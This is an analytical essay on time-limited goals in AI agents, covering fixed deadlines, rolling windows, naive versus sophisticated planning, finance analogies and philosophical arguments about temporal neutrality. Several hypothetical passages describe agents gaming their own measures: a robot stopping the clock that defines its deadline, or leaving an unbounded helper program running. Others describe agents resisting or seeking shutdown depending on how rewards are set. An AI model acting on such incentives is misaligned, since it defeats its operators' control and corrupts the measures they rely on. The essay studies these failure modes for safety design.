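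*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can replace its policy or its goal at any step. It proves that the agent's later actions remain optimal by its original goal if it foresees how a change would affect those actions and judges the results by its current goal. The model uses geometric discounting, but it can also represent a fixed deadline, because rewards may depend on the whole history. If rewards grow just fast enough to cancel the discounting and drop to zero after the deadline D, every step up to D has the same weight. An agent that ignores how a change would affect its later actions is indifferent to making it, and could move its deadline by accident.

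The theorem also assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to the change itself. At the loading bay, the other robot might react. Suppose it has no deadline and can read the first robot's goal. If the first robot visibly gave up its deadline, it would have something to lose after Friday, and the two could cooperate all week. The first robot would then gain 15 extra deliveries that count toward its original goal, instead of 5. Extending a deadline can by itself only divert effort to steps that don't count, so an agent has no direct reason to do it. But the agent may still extend its deadline because of how others will respond.

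Nothing protects the limit against changes that take effect after D. If the operator or a thief schedules a new goal for Saturday, the robot has no reason to resist. It would object only if installing the goal meant one fewer delivery by Friday, and it would help if helping meant one more. The robot is also indifferent to what the things it builds do after Friday. If a helper program without a time limit is slightly easier to write and just as useful up to Friday, the robot will write that one and leave it running.

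### When the date is uncertain

Suppose the agent doesn't know D, and after each step there is a 10% chance that the deadline has arrived. A reward at step t counts only if the deadline hasn't come by then. At step 1, the probability of that is 0.9^(t−1), so the expected weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. When the agent learns at step 4 that the deadline still hasn't come, the weights of steps 4, 5 and 6 rise from about 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59 to 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The agent has divided them all by the same number, so its preferences stay consistent.

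These are the weights of geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter mention a philosophical justification for such discounting, which is that the agent may die at any step and does not care what happens afterwards. In the payout example, such an agent takes 3/4 at step 3. Waiting one more step would raise the payout to 0.8, but the 10% risk that it comes too late reduces its expected value to 0.72.

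The chance that the deadline arrives at each step need not be constant. Whatever probabilities the agent gives to different dates, learning that the deadline hasn't yet arrived divides all the remaining weights by the same number, the probability of getting that far. If the agent is sure that D is no later than step 10, the weights decline and are zero after step 10. With a constant 10% chance, no step ever has zero weight, so an operator who leaves the date open in this way no longer has an agent that is completely indifferent to the distant future.

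In return, cooperation becomes possible again. Suppose there is a 10% chance each day that the two robots at the loading bay will stop dealing with each other. If both always cooperate, each can expect 30 deliveries. A robot that blocks today and faces blocking every day after that can expect only 14.

### The clock that defines the date

A goal with a deadline must refer to some measure of time, which the agent may be able to influence. If a delivery robot's goal counts deliveries made while the warehouse clock shows a time before six on Friday, the robot gains by stopping the clock. If the goal refers to the actual time, stopping the clock doesn't help the robot and could make it misjudge when to finish.

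A deadline can also be set as a number of the agent's own actions. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) defines an agent that takes exactly n actions and, after each one, has one fewer left to plan for. This needs no clock, but the agent may be able to do more with each action, for instance by starting a program that runs for a week. The counter must also count down. If the software reset it to n at every step, the same equations would produce a rolling window.

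A limit such as "until we switch you off" depends on an event, so it isn't a fixed deadline. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analyses an agent that knows its environment and receives zero reward after its death. The agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. Subtracting 2 from the reward at every step can therefore turn an agent that avoids being switched off into one that seeks it. With a fixed deadline at step 10, the same subtraction lowers the value of every plan by 20, so it changes no choice.

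An agent with a deadline needs a good sense of how long tasks take, even if it can't influence the clock. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* describes a coding agent that finished the first phase of a job in four minutes and then estimated that the second would take one to two weeks. An agent that overestimates the remaining work by a factor of 40 could keep giving up on tasks that it has ample time to finish.

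An agent becomes indifferent after its deadline only if it is certain that the deadline has passed. Suppose that on Saturday the robot is 99% sure that Friday is over. If Friday is over, all its options are worth nothing, so its choice depends entirely on the 1% chance that it is still Friday. This doubt shrinks the value of every plan by a factor of 100 but leaves the order of the plans unchanged. The robot therefore acts as it would have on Friday, and resists being switched off if it would have resisted then.

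## Goals that cover the next N steps

An agent with a rolling two-step window counts only the present step and the next one. In the payout example, it can take 1/2 at step 1 or wait and take 2/3 at step 2, so it waits. At step 2 its window also covers step 3, where the payout is 3/4, so it waits again. The payout is always slightly larger at the next step, which is always inside the window. At every step the agent plans to take the payout at the next one, so it never takes it and ends up with nothing. Lattimore and Hutter give this as an example of the worst behavior that time-inconsistent weights can cause.

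An agent that behaves like this is naive, because it wrongly expects to stick to its current plan. A longer window doesn't help. With a window of 100 steps, the agent always plans to take the payout 99 steps from now, so it also ends up with nothing. That is the worst possible outcome by the weights it uses at every step.

A resolute agent makes a plan at step 1 and keeps to it. With the two-step window, it takes 2/3 at step 2, even though by then it would rather wait for 3/4. It acts exactly as an agent with a fixed deadline at step 2 would, and is just as indifferent to what happens afterwards.

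A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses its best action given that prediction, rather than relying on keeping to a plan. Its later choices will depend on similar predictions about still later ones, so working out its current choice takes some game theory.

### A game between selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player, or "self". Each self controls only the action at its own step and judges outcomes by that step's weights.

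Consider the self at any step k in the two-step case. If the next self would take the payout, waiting is better, because (k+1)/(k+2) is more than k/(k+1) and still falls inside the window. If the next self would wait, the payout can't come before step k+2, where it counts for nothing, so it is better to take it now. Each self therefore does the opposite of what the next one would do, which leaves only two possible patterns:

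| Pattern | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd steps take | take | wait | take | wait | 1/2 at step 1 |
| Even steps take | wait | take | wait | take | 2/3 at step 2 |

Both patterns are subgame-perfect equilibria, so no self could do better by acting differently, even at steps the agent never reaches with the payout still available. In the odd pattern, the first self takes 1/2 because the second self would wait, and the second would wait because the third would take the payout, even though the second and third selves never get to choose.

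The first self prefers the even pattern, since 2/3 is more than 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter argue that it can choose this pattern because it moves first. The first self then waits, the second self takes the payout, and the sophisticated agent gets as much as the resolute one.

There are only two equilibria because Lattimore and Hutter don't let the agent randomise. If the agent can randomise, there are others. For example, each self from step 2 onwards could take the payout with probability 1 − 1/t², which is 3/4 at step 2 and 8/9 at step 3. Every self then expects the same from waiting as from taking the payout, so none has a reason to change its strategy. The first self expects 1/2 whatever it does.

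The argument extends to a window of N steps. A self waits if some later self inside its window would take the payout, and otherwise takes it. So if the self at step m would take it, the N−1 selves before that would wait, and the self N steps before would take it. The steps at which the agent would take the payout are therefore N apart, and the first can be any step from 1 to N. The best of these N equilibria for the first self gives N/(N+1) at step N (5/6 for N = 5, 0.99 for N = 99), which is again what a resolute agent gets. The worst gives 1/2 for any N, so a sophisticated agent that doesn't randomise always gets at least that much.

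### Choosing among the equilibria

Backward induction needs a last step to start from. The payout example has none, so suppose the operator will withdraw the payout after step 100, and the agent has a two-step window. The self at step 100 takes the payout, so the self at step 99 waits, the self at step 98 takes it, and so on back to the first self, which waits. If the operator will withdraw the payout after step 101 instead, the pattern shifts by one step and the first self takes 1/2. The agent's first choice thus depends on whether the last step, about a hundred steps away, is even or odd.

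Lattimore and Hutter use shortened games like these to prove that their setting always has at least one equilibrium. They move the end of the game later and later, and show that some sequence of the solutions converges to an equilibrium of the endless game. In the payout example, games with an even last step lead to the even pattern, and games with an odd last step lead to the odd one. Backward induction therefore doesn't determine which pattern the agent would follow in the endless game.

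Letting the first self choose the equilibrium doesn't solve the problem either, because after the first self waits, the second self can reason the same way. The even pattern gives the second self 2/3 immediately, but switching to the odd pattern would give it 3/4 at step 3. If every self can pick its favourite equilibrium, every self waits, and the agent again delays forever. The agent gets 2/3 only if its second self treats the pattern as fixed.

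Lattimore and Hutter are surprised that so little work exists on how such players would choose an equilibrium, and see the problem as another reason to use time-consistent weights. In *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, Asheim (1997) argues that this kind of planning needs a stricter condition than subgame perfection, and connects that condition to "renegotiation-proofness", the requirement that a group should not later want to swap its agreement for another.

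Renegotiation-proofness can select one equilibrium from many. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) studies successive governments that each decide how much of a country's output to save. Because the governments cannot coordinate their expectations, there are many equilibria, each leading to a different long-run stock of capital. Renegotiation-proofness selects the one with the largest stock. In the payout example, however, it rules out both patterns, because whichever self is due to take the payout would rather switch to the other pattern.

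### From Strotz to reinforcement learning

The idea of planning around one's later selves goes back to Strotz, whose 1955 paper opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up. Strotz used the term "mañana effect" for people's habit of putting off unpleasant tasks until tomorrow. People who notice this habit in themselves can restrict their later choices in advance. If they can't, they can look for the best plan among those they "will actually follow", a strategy Strotz named consistent planning.

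Strotz also proposed a formula for it. The planner should replace its own weights with geometric ones that fall at the rate its own weights are falling now. The weights inside a rolling window are all equal, so they aren't falling now, and the formula would have the agent weight every step up to the final date equally, as though it had no window.

*Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) describes how later economists corrected Strotz's analysis of consistent planning, which Robert Pollak showed to be defective in 1968. Pollak apparently also introduced the terms "naive" and "sophisticated". As *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* explains, he found that if a consumer's utility is the sum of the logarithms of consumption at each date, a naive consumer keeps revising its plans but ends up consuming the same amounts as a sophisticated one.

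In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari analysed the problem as a game between selves and looked for its equilibria. According to Ekeland and Lazrak, they also built a simple example, with a definite end, that has no equilibrium in which each self's choice depends only on how much capital is left. Steven Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) gave conditions under which an equilibrium does exist, though Ekeland and Lazrak note that it may require choices that also depend on what earlier selves did. Bernheim and Ray's *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty* (1986) showed that problems with a definite end have an equilibrium based only on the remaining capital if production is uncertain.

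Tyson points out that this work focused on sophisticated agents because Strotz's account of them needed correcting. Applied economists then made sophistication their standard assumption, but gave little argument that real people behave that way.

More recently, Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, defined all three kinds of behavior for reinforcement learning. Write V(π, h, n) for the expected value of following policy π after history h, with weights that start n steps into the agent's list instead of at the beginning. Then:

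- A policy π is resolute if, after any history h of n steps, no other policy has a higher V(π, h, n). It always uses the weights from the start of the task.
- A policy is naive if, after any history h, each action it might take is the first action of some policy that maximises V(π, h, 0). It uses fresh weights at every step and ignores whether it will carry the plan out.
- A policy π is sophisticated if, after any history, each action it might take is the best one by fresh weights, given that π itself will choose all later actions.

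In one example, an agent can buy a gym membership (value −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy a benefit (30). The agent always weights the present step by 1, the next step by 1/2 and the one after that by 1/3. Before buying the membership, it values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After buying it, the agent values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated agent goes home without buying it.

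A rolling window produces the same split when a plan causes losses just beyond the window. Suppose the delivery robot has a two-day window, and on Monday it can give up one delivery to fit a trailer. Towing the trailer on Tuesday would bring three extra deliveries but damage the wheels, losing five deliveries on Wednesday. On Monday the plan is worth −1 + 3 = 2, but on Tuesday the window includes Wednesday's losses, so towing is worth 3 − 5 = −2. The naive robot fits the trailer but never tows it, while the sophisticated robot never fits it. The resolute robot fits and tows it, which is best by Monday's weights but loses three deliveries over all three days, more than either of the others, because its plan ignored Wednesday's losses.

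Skalse and Abate prove that the three definitions agree under geometric discounting. They also cover rolling windows, which they call "bounded planning". In tasks that always end within some fixed number of steps, deterministic policies of all three kinds exist. These results don't apply to the payout example because the agent can wait forever.

Even in tasks that end, a problem can have several sophisticated policies with different values, and an equal mixture of two of them may not be sophisticated. In the payout example, if the agent mixed the odd and even patterns equally, every self would take the payout with probability 1/2. Waiting would then be worth less than 1/2 to any self, so each should take the payout for certain.

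Skalse and Abate use these definitions to study how much an observer can infer about an agent's goal from its behavior. They consider slightly noisy versions of the three policies. They find that in nearly every environment that ends, even unlimited observation of an agent with a window of two or more steps leaves its reward function uncertain. As a result, an observer couldn't reliably say what the agent should do if it discounted geometrically instead.

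### Moving horizons in finance

Financial firms and regulators use rolling windows because nobody can predict markets far ahead. Under the Basel II rules, for example, banks measured market risk over the next ten days and credit risk over the next year. *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures* (Cohen and Elliott, 2018) shows how a rolling window can lead an investor to abandon a plan.

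Their investor holds one asset, can sell it at any time but can't buy it back, and looks two periods ahead. In each period the price makes one of two equally likely moves:

| Period | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 10 |
| Third | 100 | 0.1 |

The investor dislikes risk, so Cohen and Elliott value each plan with a formula that penalises possible losses. At the start, the best plan is to hold the asset for one period and sell it before the second. This plan has a value of 0.19. After one period, the horizon includes the possible gain of 100, so the investor keeps the asset. Over the original horizon, holding it through the second period has a value of −2.49.

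But changing the plan helped the investor, whose actual choices over all three periods are worth 0.47, more than the original plan. Cohen and Elliott call a plan "dependable" if later revisions can't make it worse when valued over the whole period. They prove that plans made with a moving horizon are dependable if the investor can always plan to leave the market at the horizon. The guarantee doesn't hold if an investment involves commitments beyond the horizon, and the result can be harm like that in the robot's trailer example.

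The proof also relies on a final date by which the investor must have sold everything. A final date makes a similar difference in the payout example. If the payout is available only up to step 100, a naive agent with a two-step window waits until step 100 and takes about 0.99, more than the 2/3 that a sophisticated agent would take. The naive agent gets nothing if there is no last step or if the operator withdraws the payout without warning.

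Cohen and Elliott assume that their investor is naive. They argue that an investor who considered tomorrow's decision would have to look as far as tomorrow's horizon, and might as well use that horizon today. Repeating the argument would push the horizon into the distant future, and the moving horizon would effectively disappear. This is convincing if the horizon only reflects how far ahead the investor can see, but it doesn't apply to a goal that itself has a rolling window. The sophisticated agent in the payout example must consider an endless series of later selves to predict what its next self will do, yet it still gives no weight to anything beyond the next step.

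Tyson works through a case in which the harm is milder than endless delay. A planner lives for 100 periods, does not discount the future, and can borrow and save without interest. Its income peaks halfway through its life. If it plans over its whole life, it spends the same amount in every period, borrowing at first and repaying the debt when its income is high. If it looks only 10, 25 or 50 periods ahead, it ignores income beyond that point, and its spending rises and falls with its income. Once its horizon reaches period 100, the horizon stops moving and becomes a fixed deadline, and the planner spends a constant amount from then on.

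At every earlier moment, Tyson's planner intends to have nothing left at its horizon, but the horizon moves before the planner reaches it. Tyson notes that one could instead give the planner a savings target at the horizon, such as two years' basic expenses. The target could also be the amount the planner's original lifetime plan specified for that date. In that case, a shorter window keeps the planner closer to its original plan, because it has less time to drift before it must meet the target.

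### Programs that replan at every step

Receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, uses a similar method to run machines. A heating controller might plan the next 24 hours, carry out the first 15 minutes, measure the temperature and then make a new plan for the next 24 hours. Replanning lets it correct for a bad weather forecast or an open window. A chess program also plays one move and then searches again. In both cases, the N-step limit usually comes from how far ahead the system can plan, not from its goal.

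Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs, even though we might expect these programs to put things off forever if they behave like naive agents with rolling windows. They presume this is because few games have rewards like those in the payout example, where the reward is always available, always grows, and waiting has no penalty. Waiting does have a penalty in chess, because the opponent can use the time a player wastes.

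Even a small penalty for waiting ends the delay. Suppose the agent loses 0.01 each time it waits. With a two-step window, it now waits only while the next payout is more than 0.01 larger. The payout grows by about 0.011 from step 8 to step 9 and by about 0.009 from step 9 to step 10, so the naive agent takes 0.9 at step 9. An agent with no time limit would do the same, because the gains from waiting keep shrinking and looking further ahead wouldn't help.

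Scoring the last state reached, as chess programs do, also reduces a program's incentive to sacrifice later rewards for a gain inside the window. But the score has to account for what is lost by waiting. A program that gave an unclaimed payout a score of 1 would keep waiting and never claim it, like the naive agent.

### A simulated agent that procrastinates

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, produced endless delay in a simulation. At each step, their agent could collect a reward of 4 or take one step along a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, which gave 1,000. If it turned back, it had to start the path again. The agent had an exact model of its environment, so model errors couldn't affect its choices. It planned by sampling thousands of possible futures, looking up to ten steps ahead in most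 experiments. Over 200 steps, always following the path gave a total reward of 33,000, compared with 792 for always collecting the small reward.

The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier. With geometric discounting, they found none. Agents with a discount factor γ of 0.4 or less always took the small reward, agents with 0.6 or more always followed the path, and an agent with 0.5 switched between the two. The researchers attributed the switching to sampling errors, since the two options were close in value.

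They then tried hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), with eleven values of κ from 1 to 3. At κ = 1.8, all 200 actions were inconsistent. At every step the agent planned to collect the small reward once more and then set off along the path, but it never did, and it earned 792.

The exact value of κ is unreliable. Under the stated formula, an agent with κ = 1.8 should value the 1,000 at 100 if it sets off immediately. If it takes the 4 first, the total is only about 89, so it has no reason to delay. The paper also reports that agents with a higher κ were more patient, although the formula implies the opposite. The code or the write-up probably contains an error. Still, the recorded plans show a working program doing what the naive agent does in the payout example.

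Another agent weighted each reward by its date, with step t counting for 1/t^1.01 no matter when the agent evaluated it. These weights are time-consistent, and they make an agent more patient as it gets older. For about 100 steps, the agent took only small rewards. It then began to follow the path sometimes, and eventually always, earning 15,412 in total. The researchers detected no inconsistent actions, even though the agent's behavior changed completely.

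One of the geometric settings, γ = 1, was in effect a rolling window, because the agent weighted all rewards equally and searched only ten steps ahead. It followed the path from the start and earned the full 33,000. But within its window, setting off immediately was no better than taking the small reward first, since either way the next ten steps would contain one reward of 1,000 and four rewards of 4. An agent that broke this tie the other way would face the same tie at the next step and could go on collecting 4 forever.

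## Temporal neutrality and time-relative desire

Many philosophers would object to a rolling-window goal even before it causes the agent to change its plans. On Monday, the robot with the five-day instruction already treats a delivery on Friday as fully worthwhile and a delivery on Saturday as worthless, and they would ask what justifies the difference. The same question applies to the Friday instruction, although that instruction never leads the robot to abandon a plan.

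Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a good or bad thing does not by itself affect how much one should care about it. Philosophers have understood this view in two ways. One rules out both fixed deadlines and limits covering the next N steps, and the other rules out only the second kind.

### Equal concern for every part of a life

Discussions usually start with *The Methods of Ethics*, in which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink, 2010) explains that this principle still allows time to matter when something else varies with it. A person may prefer a present good to a later one because the present good is more certain, or save money for the years in which they will be best able to enjoy it. Brink adds a case that Sidgwick did not anticipate. Some philosophers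 think a life that goes from bad to good is better than one that goes from good to bad. If they are right, someone who cares equally about every part of their life can still want the good parts to come late.

By this standard, a robot that plans nothing for Saturday because it expects to be scrapped by then is neutral, since it would value Saturday's deliveries if it could make any. A robot with a Friday deadline gives those deliveries no value even if it is sure to be running then.

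John Rawls endorsed Sidgwick's principle in *A Theory of Justice*. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, calls this a rare point of agreement between leading Kantian and utilitarian philosophers. But Scheffler thinks Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong to believe that common sense supported the principle, because most people have strong preferences that conflict with neutrality. Two of these preferences are near bias, which is preferring to have good things soon and bad things later, and future bias, which is preferring to have pleasures still to come and pains already over.

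Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, traces the criticism of near bias to Plato, who recommended an "art of measurement" to counter the pull of nearby pleasures. Sullivan offered two limited defences of near bias at the time, but argued against both biases in the 2018 book *Time Biases*.

Brink discusses compensation, a traditional reason for equal concern. Someone who puts up with the dentist today will enjoy healthy teeth later, so the same person bears the harm and gets the benefit. A policy that harms one person to help another doesn't compensate the person harmed, which is why Rawls and others accept such trade-offs within a life but not between lives.

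This reason applies only to what is good or bad for a single person. If the robot gives up one delivery on Friday to make two on Saturday, the Saturday deliveries don't compensate the customer who misses out on Friday. An objection to time limits on goals like "maximise deliveries" therefore needs a broader principle than compensation.

### Distance from now and position in time

Sidgwick's remark about "Now" concerns distance from the present. In the same passage, he says that "the mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reason to care more about one moment than another. That would also rule out caring more about Friday than Saturday, whatever day it is now. Rawls likewise moves from "location in time" in general to preferring a lesser good because of its "nearer temporal position".

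These are two principles:

- **Neutrality about distance:** how far an outcome lies from the present, in either direction, is no reason to care about it less.
- **Neutrality about position:** no position in time is a reason to care less, and that includes dates as well as distances from the present.

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, divides biases the same way. A "centered" bias depends on where an event lies relative to the present, and an "uncentered" one does not. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, requires only that neutral preferences be indifferent to where a good lies relative to the present. Brink defines neutrality more broadly, as the view that no temporal location within a life matters for its own sake.

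A rolling window violates neutrality about distance, because a worthless delivery becomes valuable just by coming closer. A resetting limit also violates it, because "this episode" refers to a different period once the next episode begins. A fixed deadline is consistent with neutrality about distance. Under the Friday instruction, a Saturday delivery is worth nothing whether the agent evaluates it on Monday, Friday or Saturday. The deadline violates only neutrality about position, because the delivery's value depends on its date.

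Any agent that is neutral about distance in time is also time-consistent, because the weight it gives each step never changes. But a time-consistent agent need not be neutral, since geometric discounting by delay is consistent and still gives nearer steps more weight.

A rolling window might seem impartial in another way because it treats every evaluation time alike, a property called time invariance. Callender suggested that economists could defend time invariance with the arguments for temporal neutrality. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, replies that neutrality concerns when events happen, while invariance concerns when the agent evaluates them. Rawls and Sidgwick thought that people should not discount their future well-being at all, so Greene compares citing them in favour of a constant discount rate to citing an anarchist, who regards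 all taxation as theft, in favour of a flat tax.

### "That the next hour go well"

Suppose that at noon a person wants the next hour to go well and cares about nothing after that. A dentist offers them ten minutes of drilling at 12:50 or forty minutes at 1:10. They choose 1:10, because the next hour ends at 1:00. At 12:30, the next hour runs until 1:30 and includes twenty minutes of the later session, so they would rather have the ten minutes at 12:50. At both times, they could truthfully say that they want the next hour to go well, so it is unclear whether their desire has changed.

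Work on words such as "now" and "I" helps to answer this. In 1959, the logician Arthur Prior considered a person who says "Thank goodness that's over" after an ordeal. The person is glad that the ordeal is over, not that it ended on a certain date, since they may have known the date for weeks while dreading the ordeal. In 1979, the philosopher John Perry described a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting and knows that it starts at noon, but is still sitting in the office at noon and gets up only on realising that it starts now. *B-Theory, Language and Ethics* describes it as generally accepted that such sentences can't be translated into sentences that only place events before, after or at the same time as one another.

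Also in 1979, the philosopher David Lewis proposed an account of these attitudes in which the content of a belief or desire is a property that the thinker believes they have or wants to have. The person at the dentist wants to be someone whose next hour goes well. They want the same property at noon and at one o'clock, but having it at noon requires the hour from twelve to one to go well, while having it at one o'clock requires the hour from one to two to go well.

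The desire has therefore stayed the same from the person's own viewpoint, but the ranking of dated outcomes it implies has changed. Under a rolling window, the weight w(k, t) given at time k to outcomes at time t equals f(t − k), where f is 1 for distances from 0 to N − 1 and 0 for longer ones. The function f never changes, but the weights it gives to particular dates change as k advances.

Unlike someone with a time-relative desire, someone who wants the hour from twelve to one to go well ranks dated outcomes the same way all day. From their viewpoint, though, the desire is about the next hour at noon and about the previous hour at one o'clock.

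Halevy calls a desire time-invariant if it stays the same from the agent's viewpoint, and time-consistent if it keeps ranking dated outcomes the same way. So an agent can be right that its goal has never changed even while it keeps reversing its plans. The dated ranking is the one that matters for planning, because appointments and deliveries have dates.

Acting on the two kinds of desire also requires different knowledge. Perry's professor wanted to be on time for a meeting and knew it started at noon, but he could not act on this until he realized it was noon. An agent with a fixed deadline likewise needs to know the date to tell which steps still count, while an agent with a rolling window does not, because the next N steps always count.

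Temporal neutrality allows thoughts about "now". Even a perfectly neutral professor needs them to get to a meeting on time. Neutrality about distance rules out only basic desires that depend on the present moment, such as wanting the next hour to go well, whichever hour that is.

### Parfit's Tuesdays and the next twelve months

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", who cares equally about all of his future except Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs and knows that the person suffering on Tuesday will be just as much him.

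Parfit specifies that when a Tuesday comes, the man cares about what is happening to him in the normal way. Suppose that on Monday he can choose between an operation on Tuesday and one on Wednesday that would hurt a tenth as much. He books Tuesday, but on Tuesday morning he would gladly switch to Wednesday. His preferences are inconsistent because he gives a Tuesday a weight of zero until it arrives and a weight of one when it does. They are also not time-invariant, because they depend on the day of the week.

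By contrast, a person who never cares about Tuesdays, even on a Tuesday, books the same operation and keeps the appointment. Podgorski discusses a similar character, Garfield, who especially minds pain on Mondays, whether those Mondays are past, present or future. Such preferences are consistent and, like a fixed deadline, don't depend on how far away the day is. It is hard to imagine a person not minding their own agony while it lasts, but easy to imagine a robot with the same pattern of preferences. If Tuesday deliveries never count under its instructions, the robot has no reason to change its plans when Tuesday comes.

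Another of Parfit's characters has a "bias towards the next year". He cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, since half of three is less than two. Two months later, both ordeals would fall within the next year, and he would prefer the shorter one.

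This man doesn't have a time limit, because he still gives some weight to pain more than a year away. His concern is an even mixture of two simpler patterns, one with no time limit and one with a rolling window of twelve months. Pain within the next twelve months gets full weight because both patterns count it, while later pain gets half weight because only the unlimited pattern does. He would therefore never accept more than twice as much pain just to delay it beyond the twelve months. A person with only the twelve-month window would choose decades of agony starting in 13 months over one minute of pain in 11 months.

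Parfit finds the sharp line harder to defend than ordinary near bias, in which concern fades gradually. He finds it hard to see how the difference between 52 and 53 weeks could be a reason to care only half as much about a pain, even if it may be defensible to care less about a pain because it is further away. Parfit (1995), in *An Interview with Derek Parfit*, places this pattern between Future-Tuesday-Indifference and the common bias towards the near.

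Another character cares greatly about people who live less than a mile from his home and little about anyone else. The mile is measured from his home, so the boundary stays put as he moves around. In this respect it resembles a fixed deadline more than a rolling window. Parfit criticises the man's concern on the same grounds as the other characters' concerns, because it depends on a "purely positional" property that "draws an arbitrary line". If this criticism is right, an agent with a fixed deadline cannot answer it by pointing out that its plans are consistent.

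| Pattern of concern | Neutral about distance | Neutral about position | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no time limit | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed deadline | yes | no | yes |
| Never caring about Tuesdays | yes | no | yes |
| Geometric discounting by delay | no | no | yes |
| Rolling window | no | no | no |
| Bias towards the next year | no | no | no |
| Future-Tuesday-Indifference | no | no | no |

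### The arbitrariness argument

Podgorski, drawing on Sullivan's book, sets out Parfit's complaint as an argument with three premises. For a time limit, it goes as follows:

1. At any given time, a rational agent's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences.
2. Whether an outcome falls before or after the limit is an arbitrary difference.
3. The preferences of an agent with a time limit depend on that difference.
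4. The agent is therefore irrational.

A difference is arbitrary here if it gives the agent no reason to prefer one thing to another. The third premise follows from the definition of a time limit, so the dispute is about the other two.

The first premise allows ordinary tastes to be rational. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla usually enjoys chocolate more, and that enjoyment is a reason for the preference. But a delivery on Saturday may differ from one on Friday only in its date.

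A more serious reply comes from David Hume, who held that basic desires need no reasons, so someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable. Parfit answers that people's reasons usually lie in what they want, not in their wanting it. For example, a person reads a book because it is witty. Parfit thinks it is irrational to want something if nothing about it makes it worth wanting. He requires little for a desire to be rational, and defends even a whim to have parsley on the moon. But he thinks that someone who prefers the worse of two pains just because of when it comes has no reason for that preference.

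Podgorski points out that Hume's followers can still criticise desires that rest on false beliefs or conflict with one another. Sullivan regards the first premise as a basic requirement of consistency, but Podgorski disagrees. It is inconsistent to prefer apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, but it is not inconsistent to prefer apples to oranges for no reason. On this view, a follower of Hume has no objection to a fixed deadline, and would object to a rolling window only because the agent's preferences conflict over time, which may let others exploit the agent.

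Two other replies are less sweeping. Lowry and Peterson argued in 2011 that some grounds for a desire are rationally neutral, so that a desire based on them is permissible even though there is no reason to have it. In the same way, an act can be morally permissible without any moral reason to do it.

The other reply is that desires can create reasons. If people have reason to do what satisfies their desires, Garfield's aversion to pain on Mondays gives him a reason to avoid it. Podgorski shows that this follows from a familiar theory, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Garfield cannot have first acquired the aversion because of a reason that the aversion itself created, but he might have acquired it for no reason and then kept it because satisfying it is now good for him.

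The arbitrariness argument therefore succeeds only if all of these views about desire are false. Podgorski leaves open whether that is a reason to doubt the argument or the views. Either way, the argument applies equally to both kinds of time limit, so someone who wants to accept fixed deadlines and reject rolling windows needs a different argument.

Callender also objects that nobody's preferences depend on time alone, since ageing, for example, always affects how people think about the future. Greene replies that a preference is arbitrary even if nearness is only one of several things that influence it. The dispute matters little for a goal that an engineer writes as a list of weights, because those weights can depend on time alone.

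### Limits that follow something else

Some cut-offs coincide with something that matters, which casts doubt on the second premise. An operator might choose Friday because a contract ends then, and a nurse might care about a patient's comfort only until the patient dies. One can test what the limit depends on by imagining that the event moves. If the contract is extended to Sunday and the robot begins to value deliveries on Saturday, its concern depended on the contract. A defender of neutrality would not object to that, because the date mattered only because of the contract.

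But if the robot still ignores Saturday's deliveries, its goal ends at a date. The operator had a good reason for choosing that date, but the robot's goal doesn't include that reason. The defence therefore works for goals that end with a task or a life, but not for goals that end at a fixed time regardless of what happens.

The end of a rolling window is even harder to justify. A five-day window may end on the day a contract ends, but tomorrow the window will end a day later. Only something that always stays the same distance ahead could justify where the window ends.

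One candidate is psychological connection. Parfit and others have suggested that people may care less about a future self who shares fewer of their memories, beliefs and values. Podgorski objects that these connections do not fade steadily with time. A student about to go through a brief phase of extreme socialism may have more in common with their self in ten years than with their self next month.

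Podgorski also doubts that weaker connections justify caring less about pain. In one example, a patient called Jekyll needs an operation and a pill that will take away his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will hurt for one hour if he has it before taking the pill, but for two hours if he has it while the pill is working. It seems clear that he should choose the one hour of pain, even though the person who suffers for two hours would have little in common with him.

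Dale Dorsey defended near bias in 2019 by comparing it to the special concern people have for friends and family. He argued that people may favour their nearer selves because they have closer bonds with them. Podgorski replies that the usual grounds for special concern are missing. Friends have shared experiences and made each other implicit promises, but nobody has shared more with their self of next week than with their self of next year. Bonds that weaken gradually could at most justify gradual discounting, not a sudden drop to zero after N steps.

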